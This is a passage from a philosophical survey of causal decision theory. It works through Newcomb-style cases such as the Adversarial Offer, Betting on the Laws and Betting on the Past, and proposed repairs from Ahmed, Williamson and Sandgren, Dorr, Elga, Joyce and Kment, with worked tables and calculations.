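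Suppose such an agent has credence 0.5 that the Frustrater expected her to take the envelope and 0.25 that he expected her to take each box. Each box is then worth $31.25 to her, less than the $40 in the envelope. If the predictor is right 90% of the time and she deliberates until her credences stop changing, her credence that she will take the envelope ends at about 0.85. She can therefore expect to do well in Room 2, and Solomon concludes that the two rooms do not threaten a risk-averse version of CDT. Causalists who think this kind of risk aversion is irrational can instead use it to explain away the intuition that one should take the envelope.

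Solomon doesn't discuss the Adversarial Offer, but his method applies easily. A box is worth −1 + 3 × r(P(money)). If the buyer has credence 0.5 that it is full and r(p) is p², it is worth −0.25, so he leans towards declining, which makes him think that both boxes are full. At the resting point, his credence is about 0.58 that each box is full and only about 0.21 that he will decline. He would still usually buy a box, and on Monday he would be even keener to pay the 20 cents, since a risk-averse person dislikes the prospect of Tuesday more. His risk aversion would have to be much stronger to protect him reliably.

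Risk-averse CDT still recommends two-boxing, because taking both boxes adds $1,000 to every outcome. But the buyer loses money on average whatever his attitude to risk, so risk aversion doesn't seem to explain what is wrong with the purchase.

### Sets of probabilities

Oesterheld and Conitzer also suggest replacing the buyer's single credence about what is in the boxes with a set of probability functions, including one on which B1 is probably empty and one on which B2 is. He would then value each act by its lowest expected value across the set.

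A natural set contains one function for each credence he might have about what he will do. The worst case for B1 is that he is sure to buy it, which makes its value 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25. The same is true of B2, so he buys neither box. On Monday he can foresee this, so he doesn't pay the 20 cents either, and the repair prevents both losses. It also keeps two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. The worst case for either act is that the agent is sure to take both boxes, and taking one box is then worth $10,000 while taking both is worth $11,000.

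It gives up the principle that an agent should be willing to accept at least one of two complementary bets, such as a bet on rain and a bet on no rain at the same favourable odds. The two boxes are roughly like such a pair of bets, since each is full if the other is empty. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite Seamus Bradley's argument that an agent with a set of probabilities shouldn't obey this principle.

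The larger problem is that the worst-case rule requires a buyer to ignore evidence. If he knows he follows the rule, he knows he will decline, which is good evidence that both boxes contain $3. If he used that evidence, his worst case would improve and he would want to buy. To keep declining, he must retain probability functions on which he will buy a box, even though he is sure he won't. Levi might approve, because he thinks a deliberating agent should have no definite credences about her own acts. But Joyce's defence of CDT relies on using all the evidence one has.

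| Repair | Keeps two-boxing? | Stops the expected loss? | Stops the sure loss? | What it gives up or assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tossing a coin | Yes | Only if the seller can't foresee or punish it | Under the same condition | Assumes that the buyer can be unpredictable |
| Requiring ratifiability | Yes | Only with such a coin | Only with such a coin | That some available act is always acceptable |
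| Policy-CDT | Not if an earlier choice came before the prediction | No | Yes | Separability |
| Risk aversion | Yes | Not reliably | Not reliably | Weighting outcomes by their probabilities alone |
| Sets of probabilities with a worst-case rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Willingness to accept one of two complementary bets |
| Switching to EDT | No | Yes | Yes | Causal dominance |

### Does the buyer have to give up causal dominance?

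Oesterheld and Conitzer call the Adversarial Offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. They conclude that causalists must change the theory substantially, perhaps by using sets of probabilities or even by abandoning causal dominance in its usual form. They recognise that critics also object to EDT, the obvious alternative, for its advice about the smoking lesion and about transparent boxes.

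But neither buying a box nor declining it dominates the other, since buying is better if the box is full and worse if it is empty. The advice to buy comes from weighing those two possibilities by credences that ignore the link between the purchase and the prediction. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better by $1,000 however one weighs the possibilities. A causalist can therefore take both boxes there and decline both boxes here without inconsistency, provided she has some other rule for cases where no act dominates.

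## Betting on the laws of nature: can a causalist endorse a theory it believes?

Arif Ahmed's case Betting on the Laws needs no predictor, unlike the cases of the traveller in Damascus and the buyer of the two boxes, who get into trouble because someone has predicted what they will do. A scientist is about to publish a paper on whether a system of deterministic laws, L, governs the universe. Her experiments and theoretical arguments leave her with credence 0.95 in L. She has only the conclusion left to write, in which she must either endorse L or deny it. She cares only about being right, which is worth 1 to her, while being wrong is worth 0.

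Surely she should endorse L. Elga, who uses the example of Newtonian mechanics, thinks anyone whose credence in the theory is above 0.5 should endorse it. EDT gives the same answer, provided that her choice is no evidence about physics, because endorsing then has a conditional expectation of 0.95 and denying 0.05. FDT does too if its model treats L as unaffected by the output of her decision procedure. But Ahmed (2013) argues in *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* that every existing formulation of CDT gives the wrong answer, and that CDT violates the principles that motivated it.

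### Lewis's small miracles

If two possible worlds obey the same deterministic laws and are exactly alike at one time, they are exactly alike at all times. So if L is true, L and the distant past together determine what the scientist will write. To suppose that she wrote the opposite, it seems we must suppose either that L is false or that the distant past was different.

On Lewis's account, "if A were so, C would be so" is true when some world where A and C both hold is closer to ours than any world where A holds and C doesn't. The closest worlds match our history exactly until shortly before the time of A, when a "small miracle" just large enough to bring A about occurs. Afterwards, everything follows our laws again. In an example from *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Nixon doesn't press the button on his washing machine. In the closest worlds where he does, one more neuron fires in his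 brain, his finger moves, and his clothes are ready an hour later, as we would expect.

The extra neuron is a miracle by our laws, but it breaks no law of its own world, where the laws are slightly different. So if L is deterministic and true here, it is false in every closest world where someone acts differently. Elga specifies that the laws have no exceptions, so that no one can reply that L could remain true despite a single violation.

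### Ahmed's argument

Williamson and Sandgren set the argument out in three premises:

1. (endorse □→ right) entails (deny □→ right).
2. If so, P(deny □→ right) ≥ P(endorse □→ right).
3. If that inequality holds, CDT permits denying L.

Premise 1 is that whenever the scientist would be right to endorse L, she would also be right to deny it. Suppose first that she endorses L and is right. Then L is true, and L and the past together determine that she endorses it. If she had denied L, a small miracle would have occurred, so L would have been false and her denial would have been right.

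Suppose that she denies L, but would have been right to endorse it. L is then true in the closest world where she endorses it, and that world has the same past as ours. If L were true in our world too, the two worlds would have the same past and the same deterministic laws but contain different acts, which is impossible. So L is false in our world, and she is right to deny it.

Premise 2 uses only the probability calculus. If X entails Y, then Y is true whenever X is, and perhaps in other cases too. By the addition axiom,

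P(Y) = P(X) + P(Y & not-X)

and the last term can't be negative. The scientist could escape the argument by being more confident that she would be right to endorse L than that she would be right to deny it. But her credences would then break an axiom, just as the buyer of boxes could have kept his dollar by being incoherent.

Premise 3 holds because, given her values, the causal expectation of each act is her credence that she would be right if she performed it.

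### How far ahead is denying?

Let e be her credence that she will endorse L, and assume that her choice is no evidence about whether L is true. Lewis's account gives three possibilities:

| Possibility | Credence | If she endorsed L | If she denied L |
|---|---|---|---|
| She endorses L and it is true | 0.95e | Right | Right |
| She denies L and it is true | 0.95(1 − e) | Wrong | Wrong |
| L is false | 0.05 | Wrong | Right |

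The last row assumes that if L is false, it would still have been false if she had acted differently. *Decision-making under determinism* thinks this should hold in almost all such cases. The causal expectations are:

Endorsing: 0.95e

Denying: 0.95e + 0.05

Whatever she expects to do, denying L is ahead by 0.05, which is her credence that L is false. CDT therefore requires her to deny L. Dorr (2016) reaches the same stronger conclusion in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*.

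Deliberation doesn't help her, because she never wants to switch. Once she is sure she will deny L, denying is worth 0.05 and endorsing is worth 0. She expects to publish a falsehood, but she thinks endorsing L would have been worse. If a colleague asked whether she believed L, she would have to say that she did, but that L would have been false if she had endorsed it.

She is betting against what she believes, yet she passes most of the tests applied so far. Her credences obey the axioms. She passes the averaging test for every value of e, since her overall expectation and the average of her causal expectations are both 0.95e + 0.05(1 − e). Once she is sure of denying L, the causal and conditional expectations of denying it are also equal, so Demski's bookmaker can't profit from her.

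Schwarz (2021) shows in *Fixing the Past and the Laws* that one can reach the same result without Lewis's counterfactuals. Let D be the proposition that the distant past, together with L, entails that the scientist will deny L. D is about the distant past, so she can't influence it.

- If D is true, endorsing L guarantees that L is false and that she is wrong. Denying it gives her a small chance of being right.
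- If D is false, denying L guarantees that L is false and that she is right. Endorsing it leaves a small chance that she is wrong.

Denying L is better either way. Ahmed generalises this reasoning into a principle he thinks every causal theory must accept. Roughly, an act is permissible if it is at least as good as the alternative whenever we compare worlds that agree on every *particular* fact outside the agent's influence. Laws are general truths, so the principle doesn't hold them fixed. Dorr doubts that this is the best way to understand what is outside our influence.

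### Dividing the possibilities by L

Williamson and Sandgren agree that CDT as usually stated goes wrong here, but they blame the standard account of counterfactuals. Lewis's formula for CDT asks only for a list of dependency hypotheses, and the obvious list has two members, L and not-L. With those hypotheses, the causal expectations are:

Endorsing: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95

Denying: 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05

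This is the right answer, but it is puzzling because Lewis's formula and the counterfactual formula are supposed to express the same theory. They give different answers because the counterfactual calculation uses the rows of the earlier table as its hypotheses, and she does not do better by endorsing L in any of those rows.

A causalist can't pick hypotheses just because they give the answer she wants. But L and not-L look like better hypotheses than the student's "pass" and "fail", because nobody thinks the scientist can influence the laws of nature, and L settles which answer is correct. To count as a dependency hypothesis, however, L must imply that the scientist *would* be wrong if she denied it. On Lewis's account, if L is true and someone was causally determined to endorse it, L would have been false if that person had denied it instead.

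A causal graph like the one for smoking would give the right answer immediately. It would have arrows from the act and from L to whether she is right, but none from the act to L. *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* (Gallow 2022) outlines an account on which neither the laws nor the initial state of the universe would have been different if someone had acted differently. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* illustrates it with an agent who could bet that something violates the actual laws. She wins only if she bets and there is a violation. Her betting doesn't cause violations, so changing "no bet" to "bet" in the model leaves the laws intact, and she would lose.

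Williamson and Sandgren welcome any account of causal dependence that justifies dividing the possibilities by L. They develop two ways of doing so within Lewis's framework.

### Impossible worlds

No possible world combines the same laws and the same past with a different act, so Williamson and Sandgren propose reasoning about an impossible world that does. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Daniel Nolan, who wants to avoid saying "if I had dropped the cup, the laws of physics would have been different". It sounds just as wrong to say that the early stages of the big bang would have been different.

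An account that uses impossible worlds has to limit how much impossibility they contain. Otherwise, the closest world where the agent denies L might be one where she also endorses it. If L is true, she would be right in that world by endorsing it, so denying L would look no worse than endorsing it. Nolan observes that a world where Hobbes secretly squared the circle is much more like ours than a world where every proposition is true. Williamson and Sandgren likewise count a world as further from ours the more impossibilities it contains. The closest world where she denies L then has one impossibility, at the moment when she acts differently, and is otherwise as normal as it can be.

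With this change, she would be right to endorse L if and only if L is true, and right to deny it if and only if L is false, so endorsing has an expectation of 0.95 and denying has 0.05. Ahmed's principle no longer supports denying L either, because there are now worlds with the same past and laws where she denies L and is wrong.

Schwarz had suggested something similar in 2014, in *Decision-making under determinism*, but he worried about how to value an outcome in which contradictory things are true. Williamson and Sandgren answer that the value of an impossible world depends on which outcomes occur there. The scientist is wrong in the impossible world, so its value is 0. This is enough for an agent who cares only about being right. An agent who cared about something that was both true and false in an impossible world would need a further rule.

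The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the axioms of probability. Suppose the scientist has credence 0.5 in D, the proposition that the past and L together entail that she will deny L. If she supposes that she endorses L and holds both the past and the laws fixed, D keeps its probability of 0.5 and L keeps its 0.95. By the axioms, the probability that both are true is then at least 0.45. But if both are true, she denies L, so their joint probability should be 0 on the supposition that she endorses it. Elga proves that no ordinary supposition function can hold both propositions fixed for an agent who thinks L more likely true than false.

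This conflict arises when we ask for a full set of probabilities on the supposition of each act. It doesn't arise in Williamson and Sandgren's calculation, which uses only her credences in L and not-L. Someone who accepts impossible worlds can assign probabilities to them, but must then change the rule that contradictions have probability 0. Elga says that both of Williamson and Sandgren's strategies give up fairly fundamental assumptions, and that the strategies' appeal depends on whether anyone can supply new foundations.

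### A bet about the actual world

Their other strategy uses only possible worlds and changes what the bet is about. Suppose L is true and the scientist endorses it. If she had denied it, L would have been false. But our own world is still a world where L is true. Williamson and Sandgren write L@ for the proposition that *this* world obeys L, where "this world" works like a name and refers to our world even when we talk about others. If she had denied L@, she would have been wrong. CDT therefore recommends endorsing L@ whenever her credence in it is above 0.5.

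This reading is natural because physicists argue about the laws of our world and have little interest in the laws of worlds where they would have said something different. The distinction doesn't matter for most bets, such as a bet on rain, because the outcome doesn't depend on how anyone bets.

Williamson and Sandgren concede that their proposal has some odd consequences. In the nearby world where the scientist denies L, she would be correct to say that her own world doesn't obey L, but she still loses a bet on L@. They think this only shows how strange it is to interpret words like "this world" from someone else's point of view.

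L@ also fits awkwardly with one of the axioms. If our world obeys L, then it is true in every possible world that *our* world obeys L, so L@ is either necessarily true or necessarily false. The axioms give credence 1 to anything necessarily true, which seems to rule out a credence of 0.95 in L@. Williamson and Sandgren reply that a theory of credence has to allow doubt about such propositions anyway. Many philosophers think that water is necessarily H₂O, for example, but chemists still had to discover it. On this view, the axiom should require certainty only about logical truths.

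Schwarz (2021) warns more generally about bets that mention the actual world. Suppose one bet pays $1 if everything is just as it actually is, and the opposite bet pays $10 if something is not. The first bet can't lose. But if you had taken the second instead, your choice of bet would have been different from what it actually is, so it seems you would have won $10. CDT then appears to recommend betting against a logical truth.

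Schwarz thinks the sentence expresses two propositions and that we slide from one to the other. He recommends stating at the outset in which possible worlds each bet pays. He makes the point about another of Ahmed's cases, but it also applies to L@. If a journal in the nearby world awarded a prize for being right about that world's laws, the scientist would win it by denying L. The actual-world reading works only if she doesn't care about such prizes.

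### Act-state independence

A critic can simply stipulate that she does care. In other words, the bet is about L itself, and whether it wins in any world depends on whether L is true in that world. Williamson and Sandgren reply that this isn't a genuine decision problem, because it violates a condition they call act-state independence. For every dependency hypothesis K and every available act A:

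K is true if and only if (A □→ K) is true.

An agent can influence outcomes, but she shouldn't be able to influence how they depend on her acts. Most statements of CDT omit this condition because dependency hypotheses normally satisfy it.

The first row of the earlier table shows how the stipulated bet violates it. In that row, the scientist endorses L and L is true. The hypothesis is that she would be right whichever answer she gave. L would have been false if she had denied it. Endorsing L need not have been right in that case, so the hypothesis need not have been true. Williamson and Sandgren conclude that causalists who use only possible worlds should give no advice about this bet. They think our feeling that she should endorse L comes from confusing L with L@. The impossible-worlds proposal doesn't need this reply, because L would have been true in the closest worlds whenever L@ is true.

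The critic can get round the condition by reading the *dependency hypotheses* as being about the actual world too. They then stay the same whatever the scientist does, and CDT again recommends denying L. Williamson and Sandgren answer that "dependency hypothesis" is a technical term, which causalists may define as they like. This seems to be the weakest part of their case, because their main reason for reading the bet, but not the hypotheses, as being about the actual world is that it gives the right verdict. Elga adds that they rule out only hypotheses on which each act has a definite outcome, and that they rely on Lewis's account of counterfactuals to do so.

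Schwarz is also tempted to say that CDT yields no recommendation, for another reason. He prefers to state the theory in terms of causal supposition, and he suspects that it is undefined for propositions like L. If so, there may be no fact about what the scientist should do. That is hard to accept, because he shares the intuition that she should endorse L, and she still has to write her conclusion.

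### Could the past have been different instead?

Dorr and Jeremy Goodman keep the laws fixed and let the past vary. On their view, if the scientist had denied L, L would still have been true, but the universe would have been very slightly different all the way back. Her causal expectations are then 0.95 and 0.05, and she needs neither impossible worlds nor a special reading of the bet.

Dorr's main argument is about Frank, a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending L, which is true. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, L would have been false and Frank would have devoted his career to a mistake. Whenever Frank regretted doing something foolish, he could also console himself that if he hadn't done it, his life's work would have been wrong. Goodman argues from knowledge instead. He thinks people can know some deterministic laws, but that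 nobody could know something that would have been false if events had gone even slightly differently.

Lewis worried that a world with the same laws but a different present would need a very different past, because small differences tend to grow. Dorr replies that in our best deterministic theories, two worlds that start out similar enough will stay as similar as we like for any finite time. And because small differences tend to grow, a change too small for anyone to notice can decide where a roulette ball lands or whether a neuron fires, so the past would usually have differed only microscopically.

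Dorr says the view doesn't require our acts to cause past events, because one thing can depend counterfactually on another without being caused by it. Lewis also has to allow such dependence without causation for the moments between the small miracle and the act.

Ahmed objects that a theory based on a non-causal kind of dependence doesn't deserve to be called causal. Dorr isn't troubled by the name. Two-boxers naturally defend their choice by saying that they *would* get $1,000 more, and he thinks this is enough to motivate the theory. Schwarz prefers Dorr's theory to EDT but is unhappy that it could recommend an act because the past would have been better if one did it, even though the act would do nothing to make the past better.

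### Betting on History

Williamson and Sandgren try to adapt Ahmed's case into an objection to Dorr and Goodman. In their version, Betting on History, the scientist is convinced that determinism is true. She has strong evidence for H, the proposition that the universe was once in a certain exact state, and she must endorse or deny H. If the laws are fixed and the past can vary, H plays the role that L played on Lewis's account. If her credence in H is 0.95, the earlier table applies with H in place of L, and denying H beats endorsing it by 0.05.

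| What would have differed if she had acted otherwise | Advice about L | Advice about H |
|---|---|---|
| The laws (Lewis) | Deny | Endorse |
| The past (Dorr and Goodman) | Endorse | Deny |
| Neither, because the closest world is impossible | Endorse | Endorse |
| The laws, but her bets are about the actual world | Endorse | Endorse |

The case only works if H describes the past in such fine detail that, together with the laws, it determines what she writes. If H were merely the proposition that the early universe was hot and dense, H would still have been true if she had denied it, since on Dorr's view the past would have differed only microscopically. No human scientist could gather the evidence for a sufficiently detailed H, or even state it in the language of physics. *Decision-making under determinism* describes a similar case in which God might supply the evidence.

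Dorr discusses Lavinia, who avoids this by describing the past indirectly. She has devoted her career to the claim that the first million years of history, together with L, entail that there is no glass of water on her lectern during a certain debate. Dorr accepts that if someone had put a glass there, she would have devoted her career to a mistake. He finds this much less odd than the same claim about Frank, because Lavinia chose to make her career depend on what was on that lectern.

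Williamson and Sandgren reply that Newcomb's problem is far-fetched too, and that a correct decision theory never gives irrational advice. That is a fair standard for a finished theory. But when we are choosing between flawed theories, it seems relevant that Lewis's account gives bad advice to anyone who is asked about Newtonian mechanics, while Dorr's does so only to people with evidence that no experiment could give them.

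*Decision-making under determinism* also describes a version of the case that causes trouble for EDT. The scientist has strong evidence for L and for a proposition about the past which, together with L, entails that she will endorse both. She can endorse the pair or deny that both are true. If she denies it, at least one of the two must be false, so denying is certain to be correct and has a conditional expectation of 1. Endorsing has a lower conditional expectation unless she is certain that she would be right. EDT therefore recommends denying the pair even though she firmly believes it. CDT recommends endorsing it if we treat the pair as a single dependency hypothesis.

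Schwarz's intuition in 2014 was that the agent should endorse the pair. This is less obvious than in the original case, because she knows that if she denies the pair, she will be right. Williamson and Sandgren agree that holding the laws fixed can lead to absurd advice once an agent knows what the laws determine about her own choice. For such cases they add a separate rule, which they call Selective Causal Decision Theory.

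## Betting on the past: can one affirm determinism and always take both boxes?

The scientist who denies L at least has a small chance of being right. In another of Ahmed's cases, Betting on the Past, CDT recommends a bet that the agent is certain to lose.

In the version in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie is certain that determinism is true. Billie offers her two bets on a proposition P, and she must take one of them. She takes bet 1 by raising her hand and bet 2 by lowering it. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she will now lower her hand. The payoffs in dollars are:

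| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raises her hand) | 10 | −1 |
| Bet 2 (lowers her hand) | 1 | −10 |

Nothing Suzie does now can affect the world of 10 million BC, and bet 1 pays $9 more than bet 2 whether P is true or false. CDT therefore recommends bet 1, for the same reason that it recommends taking both boxes. But Suzie knows before she chooses that if she takes bet 1, the past did not determine that she would take bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. She also knows that if she takes bet 2, P is true and she wins $1.

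EDT recommends bet 2, which has a conditional expectation of 1, compared with −1 for bet 1. FDT also recommends bet 2 if its model treats P as depending on the output of Suzie's decision procedure. It isn't obvious that the model should, because nothing was running or modelling that procedure ten million years ago.

Let q be Suzie's credence in P, which is also her credence that she will take bet 2. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, the distant past would have been the same if she had acted differently, so CDT uses q for both bets:

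Bet 1: 10q − (1 − q) = 11q − 1

Bet 2: q − 10(1 − q) = 11q − 10

Once she is sure of taking bet 1, q is 0, so she expects to lose $1 and thinks she would have lost $10 on bet 2. She passes the averaging test for every value of q, since her overall expectation and the average of her causal expectations are both 2q − 1. As in Betting on the Laws, there is nothing wrong with her credences, and the problem is how she acts on them.

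*Causal Decision Theory is false* makes this clearer by relabelling the columns. Suzie can win by taking bet 1, or lose by taking bet 2, only if something breaks the actual laws of nature. So taking bet 1 amounts to staking $1 at 10 to 1 on a breach of the laws, which she is certain won't happen.

A causalist may reply that this is just Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, in which two-boxers also end up with less. The paper answers that many thoughtful people take both boxes even then, whereas everyone its author asked, in seminars and in pubs, preferred bet 2. But that was an informal poll, and a two-boxer could conclude that the people asked were wrong. The paper's better answer is that one can dismiss a perfect predictor as science fiction, but plenty of sensible people believe that the past and the laws of nature determine what we do.

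Suzie is in this predicament partly because she must take one of the bets. If she could refuse both, CDT would permit it, because once she was sure of refusing, bet 1 would be worth −$1. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, describe a case in which refusing is allowed and CDT still goes wrong. Simone can accept or refuse a bet on H, a proposition about the past. Accepting wins her a $10,000 car if H is true and loses her $10 if it is false. Her credence in H is 0.99, but she knows that H and the laws together determine that she will refuse.

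Under CDT, accepting is initially worth about $9,900, although the only result the laws of nature allow if Simone accepts is a loss of $10. Deliberation hardly helps, because although her credence in H falls as she leans towards accepting, accepting remains worth more than refusing until that credence reaches about 0.001. Her deliberation settles there, with Simone about 99.9% confident that she will accept a bet she is certain to lose if she accepts it.

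### Elga's two questions

Perhaps a better version of CDT would avoid these verdicts and those in Betting on the Laws. Elga shows that a very large family of theories cannot. He begins with two questions:

1. If you care only about speaking the truth, and are confident that a certain deterministic theory is true, must you say yes when someone asks whether it is true?
2. If you face a problem like Newcomb's, in which taking both boxes causally dominates taking one, must you take both?

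Elga is a causal decision theorist and would like to affirm determinism and always take both boxes, but he proves that no *suppositional* theory allows this. A theory is suppositional if it values each act by its expected utility under a supposition function, as EDT and the main versions of CDT do.

Betting on the Laws represents the question about truth. The agent raises her hand to endorse the deterministic theory, D, and keeps it down to deny D. To represent the question about boxes, Elga uses Newcomb on the Past, a relative of Ahmed's case. H is now the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that she will raise her hand. The truth of H is worth a large amount M to her, and keeping her hand down is worth a small amount T.

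| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raises her hand | M | 0 |
| Keeps it down | M + T | T |

H takes the place of the million, and keeping her hand down takes the place of taking both boxes.

### The proof

If D and H are both true, the agent raises her hand. If D is true and H is false, she keeps it down. So when she supposes an act, one combination of D and H must have probability 0. Letters stand for the other probabilities:

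| | D and H | H but not D | D but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing she keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

No letter is negative, and each row sums to 1.

In Betting on the Laws, she is right to endorse D with probability a and right to deny it with probability d + f. She should endorse it only if

a > d + f

In Newcomb on the Past, raising her hand is worth M(a + b) and keeping it down is worth Md + T. A committed two-boxer keeps her hand down however small T is compared with M. If H were even slightly less probable on the supposition that she keeps her hand down, a small enough T would reverse her preference. So she needs

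d ≥ a + b

Together the two inequalities give

a > d + f ≥ a + b + f

which requires b + f to be less than zero. That is impossible, since neither b nor f is negative.

The algebra reflects a conflict between taking both boxes and affirming D. The two-boxer must not let H become less probable when she supposes that she keeps her hand down. But if her hand is down and H is true, D must be false. So on that supposition, the probability that denying D would be right must be at least as high as the probability she gives to H.

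A numerical example shows where existing theories fail. Suppose her credence in D is 0.95, she thinks the two acts are equally likely, and if D is false, H has a probability of 0.5 whichever act she chooses.

| How she supposes an act | Right if she endorses D | Right if she denies D | H, if she raises her hand | H, if she keeps it down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning (EDT) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.025 |
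| Holding the past fixed (Lewis) | 0.475 | 0.525 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Holding the laws fixed (Dorr) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.025 |

Under EDT and Dorr's version of CDT, the agent endorses D but raises her hand for the sake of H, which amounts to taking one box. Under Lewis's version, she keeps her hand down and denies D. Elga's proof shows that no new row in the table could give the answer he wants in both problems.

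The proof requires each letter to stand for the same number in both inequalities. So the agent must have the same credences in both problems, and her theory must use the same supposition function in both. Elga admits that the set-up is slightly artificial, because the agent's values differ between the problems while her credences, including any about her own values, stay the same.

### Giving up one of the answers

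One could answer no to the question about truth by holding that our acts influence the laws. Elga reports that Bales has some sympathy with this idea if the laws are merely summaries of what happens.

Dorr's approach implies that one cannot affirm determinism and always take both boxes. If the past would have been slightly different had the agent acted differently, she has a reason to raise her hand. Elga thinks a defender could tolerate this, because hardly anyone cares about the exact state of the world in 1900. Dorr's approach also yields the right choice for Suzie, since P would have been false if she had raised her hand.

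But Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, redesigns her bets. He keeps the payoffs but replaces P with the proposition that the laws, together with yesterday's state of the *actual* world, determine that she will lower her hand. If the laws would have been the same whatever she did, so would the truth value of this proposition, and raising her hand dominates again, even though it still loses $1 for certain.

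### Giving no weight to breaches of law

Selective Causal Decision Theory, which Sandgren and Williamson designed for cases like Suzie's, changes how CDT calculates an act's expectation. The agent first rules out any combination of an act and a dependency hypothesis that is not worth taking seriously, such as one that she knows would break a law of nature. For each act, she then drops the hypotheses she has ruled out in combination with it and scales up her credences in the rest so that they sum to 1. She uses these credences to calculate the act's causal expectation.

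Under the laws of nature, Suzie can't take bet 1 if P is true, or bet 2 if P is false. Bet 1 is therefore worth −1 and bet 2 is worth 1, so she takes bet 2. Simone refuses her bet for the same reason. In standard CDT, an agent can ignore a hypothesis only by giving it zero credence for every act. The selective theory lets her ignore it when evaluating one act and still consider it when evaluating another.

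*Causal Decision Theory is false* anticipates this move and argues that no theory worth calling causal could make it. Causalists evaluate acts by what would happen if the agent did something she isn't going to do, so all four cells in Suzie's table should count. Sandgren and Williamson reply that some true counterfactuals are irrelevant to a decision. Simone would win a car if she accepted, but she knows that she can't lawfully bring this about, and hoping for it would be wishful thinking. They insist that she excludes the outcome because of her beliefs about the laws, not because accepting would be evidence against H. In these two cases, their results are the same as EDT's, and only the reasoning differs.

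A 2019 argument by Toby Solomon makes Selective CDT harder for two-boxers to accept. As Elga presents it, supposing an act shouldn't change the probability of anything the agent can't influence. Two-boxers use this principle when they give the million the same probability of being in the box whichever act they suppose. If Suzie applies it to P, she must give weight to the possibility of winning $10 with bet 1, which Selective CDT excludes. Sandgren and Williamson can answer that outwitting Newcomb's predictor is merely unlikely, while winning with bet 1 is impossible under the actual laws.

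This answer limits how far they can defend two-boxing. Suppose an agent knows that the opaque box can contain the million only if the past and the laws determine that she will take one box, and that it can be empty only if they determine that she will take both. Selective CDT then excludes "both boxes, million" and "one box, empty", and recommends taking one box. Elga therefore treats the theory as a way of rejecting dominance in cases like Newcomb on the Past. Selective CDT also doesn't help with Betting on the Laws, for which Williamson and Sandgren need impossible worlds or bets about the actual world.

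### Is Suzie making a decision at all?

Joyce's response is more conservative. He thinks an agent has no real choice under the hypothesis that the past and the laws rule out all but one act. When outcomes depend on such hypotheses, CDT needs to give advice only for the possibility that they are false.

Sandgren and Williamson object with a case in which no hypothesis settles the act completely:

| | P, which rules out A | Q, which rules out B | R, which rules out C |
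|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Each hypothesis leaves two acts open, so the agent has a real choice even by Joyce's standard. Anyone who does A gets nothing, because A pays 100 only if P is true, and P rules A out. Anyone who does B or C gets 10. With equal credence in the three hypotheses, CDT assigns A a value of about 33 and B and C a value of about 7 each. If the agent deliberates until her credences stop changing, she ends with credence 17/19 that she will do A. Selective CDT assigns A a value of 0 and B and C a value of 10 each.

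Kment describes a case with higher stakes, in which an agent who is almost certain of determinism can bet on it or against it. If determinism is true, she wins $1 million by betting on it and loses $1 million by betting against it. If it is false, she wins nothing by betting on it and $1 by betting against it. By Joyce's reasoning, as Kment applies it, she should ignore the possibility that determinism is true and bet against it to gain $1. It is hard to believe that she should disregard a hypothesis she is nearly certain of merely because, if true, it settles what she will do.

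### How sure must the agent be of a breach of law?

Selective CDT needs a standard for when to exclude an outcome. Suppose Suzie is only 99% confident that P would determine her to take bet 2, and 99% confident that its falsity would determine her to take bet 1. Sandgren and Williamson describe a strict standard, on which she excludes an outcome only if she is certain that it would break a law. She then keeps all four outcomes and takes bet 1. With a confidence threshold below 99%, she takes bet 2. On a standard based on knowledge, whether she excludes an outcome depends on whether she knows that it would break a law.

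They don't choose between the strict standard and the threshold. Under the strict standard, a tiny doubt reverses the advice, which they defend by saying that such a doubt can make an impossible outcome possible. Under the threshold, the advice still reverses, but at a different point, which they suggest might be vague.

Kment offers a variant of Suzie's case that causes trouble under any of these standards. Yesterday someone tossed a biased coin with a 40% chance of heads. If Suzie raises her hand, she wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. If she lowers it, she wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Raising her hand guarantees that P is false, so she wins only if the coin landed heads, which had a 40% chance. Lowering it guarantees that P is true, so she wins if the coin landed tails, which had a 60% chance.

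She can win or lose with either act without violating the laws of nature, so Kment argues that Selective CDT excludes neither outcome. The theory then assigns a value of 0.4 + 0.6q to raising her hand and 0.6q to lowering it, where q is her credence in P. It therefore recommends raising her hand, even though that act gives her the worse chance of winning. This suggests that Sandgren and Williamson are right to exclude violations of the laws but do so too late, after the theory has grouped together different ways of winning.

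### Averaging EDT and CDT

Kment's own theory begins with an argument for two-boxing. If the agent knew what was in the opaque box, she would take both boxes whatever it contained. She should do what she would do with that knowledge, so she should take both. Kment extends this to an adviser who knows all the facts that the agent's decision doesn't affect, including the laws and the past. The agent should value an act at her best estimate of the value the adviser would give it.

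If those facts determine what the agent will do, however, the adviser can't evaluate any other act without ignoring something he knows. Kment concludes that she should evaluate each act on the assumption that the facts allow it. It follows that she should use EDT on the assumption that they determine whether she performs the act, and CDT on the assumption that they don't:

value of A = w × (EDT's value if they do) + (1 − w) × (CDT's value if they don't)

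The weight w is Suzie's credence that the facts settle whether she does A, given that they allow A. She is certain of determinism, so w is 1 for both her bets and she takes bet 2. In the version with the coin, the theory assigns 0.4 to raising her hand and 0.6 to lowering it.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent should take both boxes if she is certain that nothing beyond her influence determines her choice, and one box if she is certain that something does. Kment says that between these extremes the answer depends on the details of her credences. With the 99% predictor used throughout, even a very low credence in determinism favours taking one box.

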